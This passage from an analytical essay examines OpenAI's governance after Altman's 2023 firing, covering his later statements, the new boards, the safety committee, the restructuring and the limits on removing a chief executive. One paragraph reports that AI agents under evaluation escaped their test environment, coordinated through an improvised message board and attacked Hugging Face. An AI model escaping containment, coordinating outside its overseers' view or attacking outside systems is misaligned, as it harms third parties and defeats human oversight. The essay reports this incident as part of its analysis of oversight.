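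Altman's accusation of deception also helps the former directors' case in one respect. He thought he had been told one thing while the directors were doing another, and after two days of this he was ready to leave for good. Murati, Sutskever and Toner said he had treated them the same way for much longer.

Altman also addressed some of the specific allegations in his Bloomberg interview, while *Reflections* addresses none of them. Asked what the board had meant by "not consistently candid", he said that he remembered the launch of ChatGPT differently from the directors, but confirmed that he had not told them it would be a huge deal. He also discussed the OpenAI Startup Fund, in terms that Mowshowitz found disingenuous. He denied having been "sneaky" and said that, because OpenAI was moving so fast, "the board did not understand the full picture". The directors had also said that they did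 not have the full picture, and the dispute is over whether he kept it from them.

Altman's clearest admission was about his attempts to change the board. Futurism reported him saying that he had had problems with "various board members" over what he saw as conflicts of interest or other bad behaviour, and that they "were not happy with the way" he had tried to get them off the board. "Lesson learned on that," he added. His March 2024 apology had mentioned only one director. The statement confirms that he was trying to remove people whose job was to supervise him. That alone is not damning, because a chief executive who sits on the board may properly argue that a colleague should leave. But Hetzner reported that Toner accused him of lying to other directors to achieve it. Altman conceded that his method was wrong but did not say what it was, so he neither accepted nor answered the charge.

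He was more generous about the directors' motives. People at OpenAI still mocked Toner for saying that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Altman said he thought she had meant it and that this was "what courage of convictions actually looks like". He called the old board's conviction "misplaced but genuine" and disagreed with all its conclusions. He said the directors had feared that AGI was close and that OpenAI was handling it irresponsibly. This was a nobler motive than the one they had claimed, and it had less to do with him. But Toner had denied that any breakthrough frightened them, and WilmerHale had found that safety concerns did not cause the firing.

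### The 2026 blog post and the trial

In April 2026 the New Yorker published its investigation of Altman, which drew on memos by Sutskever and, as Semafor noted, by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who now runs Anthropic. Days later a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Altman responded to both in a blog post the same day. He called the article "incendiary", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend*, but also wrote that he was not proud of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board", which had led to "a huge mess for the company". He apologised to people he had hurt.

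This was his fullest acceptance of blame so far. *Reflections* had described a collective failure by well-meaning people, himself included, but here he named his own conduct as a cause of the mess. He also wrote that he was not proud of being "conflict averse". That could explain part of what Murati described, because someone who dislikes confrontation may tell each colleague what they want to hear. It explains the attempts to remove directors less well. The admission also partly supports the board's position, because the board could not oversee OpenAI on the basis of inaccurate statements, whatever his reasons for making them.

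On 12 May 2026 Altman testified in Musk v. Altman and denied any intent to deceive. He was also questioned about his conditions for returning in November 2023. With his denial, the two sides have now contradicted each other under oath, though not on every point. Murati testified that Altman's statement about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review was false. Her evidence and his denial could both be true, because a false statement can be made without intent to deceive.

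Musk lost the case on 18 May because he had sued after the legal time limit, so no court ruled on Altman's candour. A verdict on the merits might not have settled that question either, because Musk was suing over OpenAI's structure. What Altman had told his directors in 2022 and 2023 was only evidence about his character and how the nonprofit worked.

Altman has said little about the firing since the trial. In September 2026 he told Fortune that running Y Combinator, whose start-ups were free to ignore him, had taught him that "at best you can govern—you don't get to, like, rule". He also defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure", saying it let the company act against its shareholders' interests (Sataua, 2026, *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern*). He said he would tell investors if AI development had to slow down, and that this was "not a hard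 decision". He had made the same argument in Abu Dhabi in June 2023. The argument covers how OpenAI could resist its investors, but it depends on Altman making the right choice and leaves out what would happen if he made the wrong one.

On 16 November 2026, a day short of three years after the firing, an interviewer at a Semafor event asked Altman whether Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, should get his job back. The resignation had set off wide discussion (ABC News, *What tech CEOs are saying about the saga around Jensen Huang’s exit*, 2026). The interviewer said a letter supporting Huang looked copied from the one Altman's supporters had written in 2023. Most of the 700 people who signed that earlier letter had known very little about the board's reasons. Altman said he felt strong empathy for Huang and still remembered his own ouster (Constantin,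 *‘Heroes have flaws’*, 2026), but he did not think he knew enough to say whether Huang should return.

### Whether he changed his mind

Altman argued against concentrated power over AI throughout this period. In June 2023 he said that no one person should be trusted with AI, in March 2024 that no one person should control it, and in April 2026 that power over it "cannot be too concentrated". Before the firing, he cited the board's power to dismiss him as a reason for the public to feel safer, but afterwards he mainly criticized the people who held that power, saying they were too few, lacked experience and answered to nobody.

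There is a good case that Altman learned something and said so. He wanted a more accountable board before he was fired, having talked about elected representatives in 2016 and a democratised board in June 2023. The old board was too small, and one of the directors who voted to dismiss him said it handled the dismissal poorly. Altman also told Fridman something that hurt his own position, when he could easily have repeated that the board was able to fire him. He accepted more blame over time, taking none in December 2023 but saying in April 2026 that he had handled a conflict "badly".

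Critics can point out that Altman began to call the directors' lack of accountability a clear problem only after they had used their power against him. He had known for years that they chose their own colleagues and answered to no shareholders, and he had described this independence to the Senate as a safeguard. His regrets concern tone and method, and he has never identified a particular statement to the board that he now considers misleading. Mowshowitz thinks Altman understands what happened much better than he lets on, and disputes that OpenAI's governance became stronger.

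His appeals to democracy have drawn a similar objection. In the April 2026 post he wrote that the democratic process must remain "more powerful than companies". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, agreed but contrasted this with OpenAI's lobbying. The company had opposed a California bill on safety standards for advanced AI, worked to weaken the European Union's AI Act and backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. A company can favour regulation and still oppose particular laws. But if the board's power over Altman is as weak as he admitted to Fridman, his own argument leaves government as the main check, and OpenAI has spent money on lobbying to keep it weak.

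The record fits a change of emphasis better than a change of principle. Altman never said that a board should be unable to fire him, and at Davos he seems to have said that it should be able to, but he stopped presenting that power as sufficient. The critics are right that he noticed its defects late, but the defects were real. The most serious was that the directors followed their own rules in November 2023 and he was still back in five days. He mentioned this defect to Fridman but left it out of *Reflections*.

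## Whether a board can remove Altman now

OpenAI's directors can still fire Altman, and they now need a smaller share of the other directors' votes if they decide by simple majority. In November 2023, every director except Altman and Brockman had to agree. The board of the company he runs now has nine members, and he is the only executive among them, so five of the other eight could remove him by simple majority. But the former directors had enough votes to fire him and still failed to keep him out. The changes since then matter mainly for whether a board would use its power and whether its decision would last.

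### The new board

When Altman formally resumed his job on 29 November 2023, the board had three members, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. He and the outgoing directors had agreed on them during the talks over his return. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft would join the board as a non-voting observer. Altman had no seat, so two of the three directors could have dismissed him for just over three months, while the board waited for the WilmerHale review.

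On 8 March 2024 the board expressed "full confidence" in Altman and gave him back his seat on it. OpenAI (2024) announced three other directors the same day: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. They had the kind of experience that Altman and Sutskever both said the old board lacked.

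Altman's seat gives him a vote, but the other directors could still plan his removal without him, as the directors did in 2023. The board's declaration of confidence in him is probably the bigger obstacle. Directors who have publicly backed a chief executive after an inquiry need new grounds to dismiss him without suggesting that their earlier judgment was wrong.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 scorecard by critics of the restructuring. Taylor chairs both boards. D'Angelo is the only one left of the four who voted to fire Altman. Two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. OpenAI was then considering a stock-market listing that might come in 2027, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board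 as an IPO looms*.

The two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and Paul Christiano. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. The Foundation appointed him in September 2026 and made him a non-voting observer at the company. Because the two men have no vote there, they owe no duty to investors, but the directors with the clearest responsibility for safety also cannot vote on who runs the company. They would have to act through the Foundation, which can replace the company's directors. If a simple majority is enough, they would need the support of four of the nine people who sit on both boards.

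Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, goes further and doubts that the board is independent at all, writing that Altman selected the current board himself. That overstates Altman's part, since D'Angelo had voted to fire him and the old directors proposed Summers. The directors' business ties are a better-documented concern. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists Taylor's company, Sierra, as an OpenAI partner, and reports that D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman hold shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) adds that the firms Vélez and Vince run are prominent OpenAI customers. These ties give several directors a reason to fear another week like the one in November 2023, but they don't show that the directors would protect a dishonest chief executive, who could hurt their businesses too.

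### A committee that can stop a release

In May 2024 the board set up the Safety and Security Committee to oversee OpenAI's safety decisions and made Altman a member, which gave him a role in overseeing his own decisions. In September OpenAI turned it into an independent committee under Kolter, and Altman was no longer a member, according to *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, a news report from that month.

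An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Finally, the committee can overrule a decision to release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.

The committee has used this power. Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On other occasions, he said, the committee's requests for more data had delayed a release. He recalled no pushback. Nobody has said publicly which models these were or what worried the committee.

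The committee cannot dismiss Altman, but it could make the directors less dependent on what he tells them. In 2022, the directors learned of the unapproved GPT-4 test only by chance. Kolter may now attend every meeting of the company's board, and he must receive everything its directors receive, including any additional safety information.

OpenAI's worst known safety failure tested this arrangement in July 2026. AI agents that the company was evaluating escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain, the agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but decided they did not need to stop it. It is unknown whether anyone told the committee. If nobody told Kolter before the attack, his right to information was of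 little use. The campaign also found no sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff.

Taylor's testimony at the trial suggests he sees the Foundation's role as modest. When asked whether it had staff working on AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research, so his answer doesn't amount to denying that the Foundation has oversight duties. It is still an odd description, because he chairs the Foundation and it is supposed to check the company.

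### How the nonprofit nearly lost its power over him

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit's board unable to dismiss Altman. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) quotes this announcement and concludes that the nonprofit would have kept only the powers of a minority shareholder.

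The plan would have addressed Altman's complaint that nonprofit directors are accountable to nobody by making them accountable to investors. In *Reflections*, published in January 2025, Altman thanked people for building "a stronger system of governance", just after OpenAI had proposed removing the nonprofit from that system.

OpenAI gave up its first restructuring plan in May 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. In a letter to employees, quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, Altman wrote, "We are moving to a normal capital structure where everyone has stock," and called the revised plan "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler". By September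 2026 he was praising the resulting complicated structure for letting OpenAI act against its shareholders' interests, although the company's first plan would have given investors far more control.

OpenAI settled with both states in October 2025. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board can remove the company's directors and has the sole power to appoint them. These rights come with a special class of stock, Class N, which the Foundation holds separately from its 26% stake in the company. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell the whole stake and still control the company's board.

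Not For Private Gain found in the company's filings that shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes this power, too, as exclusive to the Foundation. Shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which is three people on a board of nine. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes the removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. Investors could hardly reverse a dismissal of Altman this way, but in 2023 they had no vote against the directors at all.

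The settlement also makes it harder for Altman to get super-voting shares, which he has always said he does not want. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that carry a vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some acquisitions. However, most of the people who would give that approval are also directors of the company.

The grounds for a dismissal have also changed, though less obviously. In 2023 the directors owed their duty to the mission in every decision. Now the company's directors must consider only the mission on matters of safety and security, but must weigh it against shareholders' interests on other matters. The former directors fired Altman for a lack of candour, and WilmerHale found that product safety was not the reason. If the company's board dismissed him for a lack of candour today, investors could argue that it had to take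 their losses into account. The directors could reply that a chief executive who misleads them about safety reviews is a safety issue. The settlement does not define the term precisely enough to determine who would be right. Directors acting as the Foundation's board would still owe their duty to the mission alone.

The nine people on both boards have the difficult task of remembering which duty applies in which meeting, and the settlement requires them to take annual training on it. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the result was better than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

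The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, are the one outside check on the Foundation's directors. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", so Altman was not quite right to tell Fridman that nonprofit directors answer only to themselves. Jennings and Bonta could in principle go to court if the Foundation kept company directors who were undermining the mission, but they cannot dismiss Altman themselves.

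A stock-market listing could reopen the question of whether a board can remove Altman. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration document to the American securities regulator but had not decided when to list. Because the draft is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether it changes anyone's voting rights or the power to dismiss Altman. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to surrender its sole right to appoint directors, which gives Bonta time to object but no veto. Jesse Fried, a corporate-law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that if the structure depressed the share price, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement.

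### Was 2023 a fair test?

Many critics think the events of November 2023 proved that a nonprofit board cannot control a company like OpenAI. *Developments — Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that Microsoft and "an irreplaceable labor force" got Altman reinstated. It calls them "superstakeholders", meaning people other than ordinary shareholders who hold large claims on a start-up's future profits. OpenAI had limited its investors' rights so that they could not push it towards profit, but it paid its staff and its main supplier in ways that gave them the same motive. It had no means of restraining either, so on this view a better board would also have failed to keep him out.

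The best reply is that these directors did almost nothing to make the firing succeed. They neither prepared Microsoft nor gave the staff their reasons, and an episode with such avoidable mistakes cannot show what a competent board would have achieved. But if a board consults widely before it acts, the chief executive is more likely to find out, as Sutskever feared.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) conclude instead that the danger is giving such directors too much freedom. They compare OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a self-perpetuating group of independent directors who could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment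 by American states followed. Unilever overrode the directors in 2022 by giving the licensee permanent rights, and later spun off its ice-cream business. Fried thinks the OpenAI directors who fired Altman likewise "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it", because he outlasted them at the company. He told Gioino that today's directors are not "really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023".

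Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough majority of investors can abolish the trust that appoints most of the directors. He expects the threat to make the trustees back off before they go too far. The obvious objection is that trustees who back off whenever investors are angry enough will be useless when safety is most expensive. In judging OpenAI, Fried also assumes that the firing was an attempt to increase safety, which is not what WilmerHale found. He is also generalising from three companies, one of them untested.

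Others, including Toner and McCauley in The Economist, conclude that no company board can do this job and that governments must. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, stresses the "enduring importance of external regulation" of how corporations use AI and the danger of letting corporations undermine it, though he also discusses how boards might adapt. The restructuring is good evidence for this position. Two elected officials, Jennings and Bonta, stopped a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, and there is no sign that the nonprofit's own directors tried to. But they had that authority only because OpenAI was a charity, so in this case public regulation depended on the nonprofit structure and was not a substitute for it.

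Nobody in this argument denies that the former directors had the legal power to fire Altman. The disagreement is about how much that power counts when the people its use would hurt can leave. OpenAI's staff could go to Microsoft, and Unilever could leave the ice cream business. Even the attorneys general had to consider this. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state among the department's gains.

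Kolter's two delays show that legal power does count when using it does little harm, since nobody resigns over a late release. Removing Altman would do far more harm, and the nonprofit has more to lose than it did in 2023, when it owned roughly 2% of a company valued at about $86 billion, plus a right to profits above the investors' caps. The Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, by Not For Private Gain's figures. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Toner could say in 2023 that the company's destruction might serve the mission, but a director who said so now would also be proposing to destroy most of the Foundation's endowment.

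The same growth makes it harder for the staff to leave together. In 2023, Microsoft could offer within a weekend to match everyone's pay, but a rival would now have to compensate them for much more valuable shares. If it could not, many employees might stay after a dismissal they disliked, particularly if the directors gave them a convincing reason for it, which they did not do in 2023.
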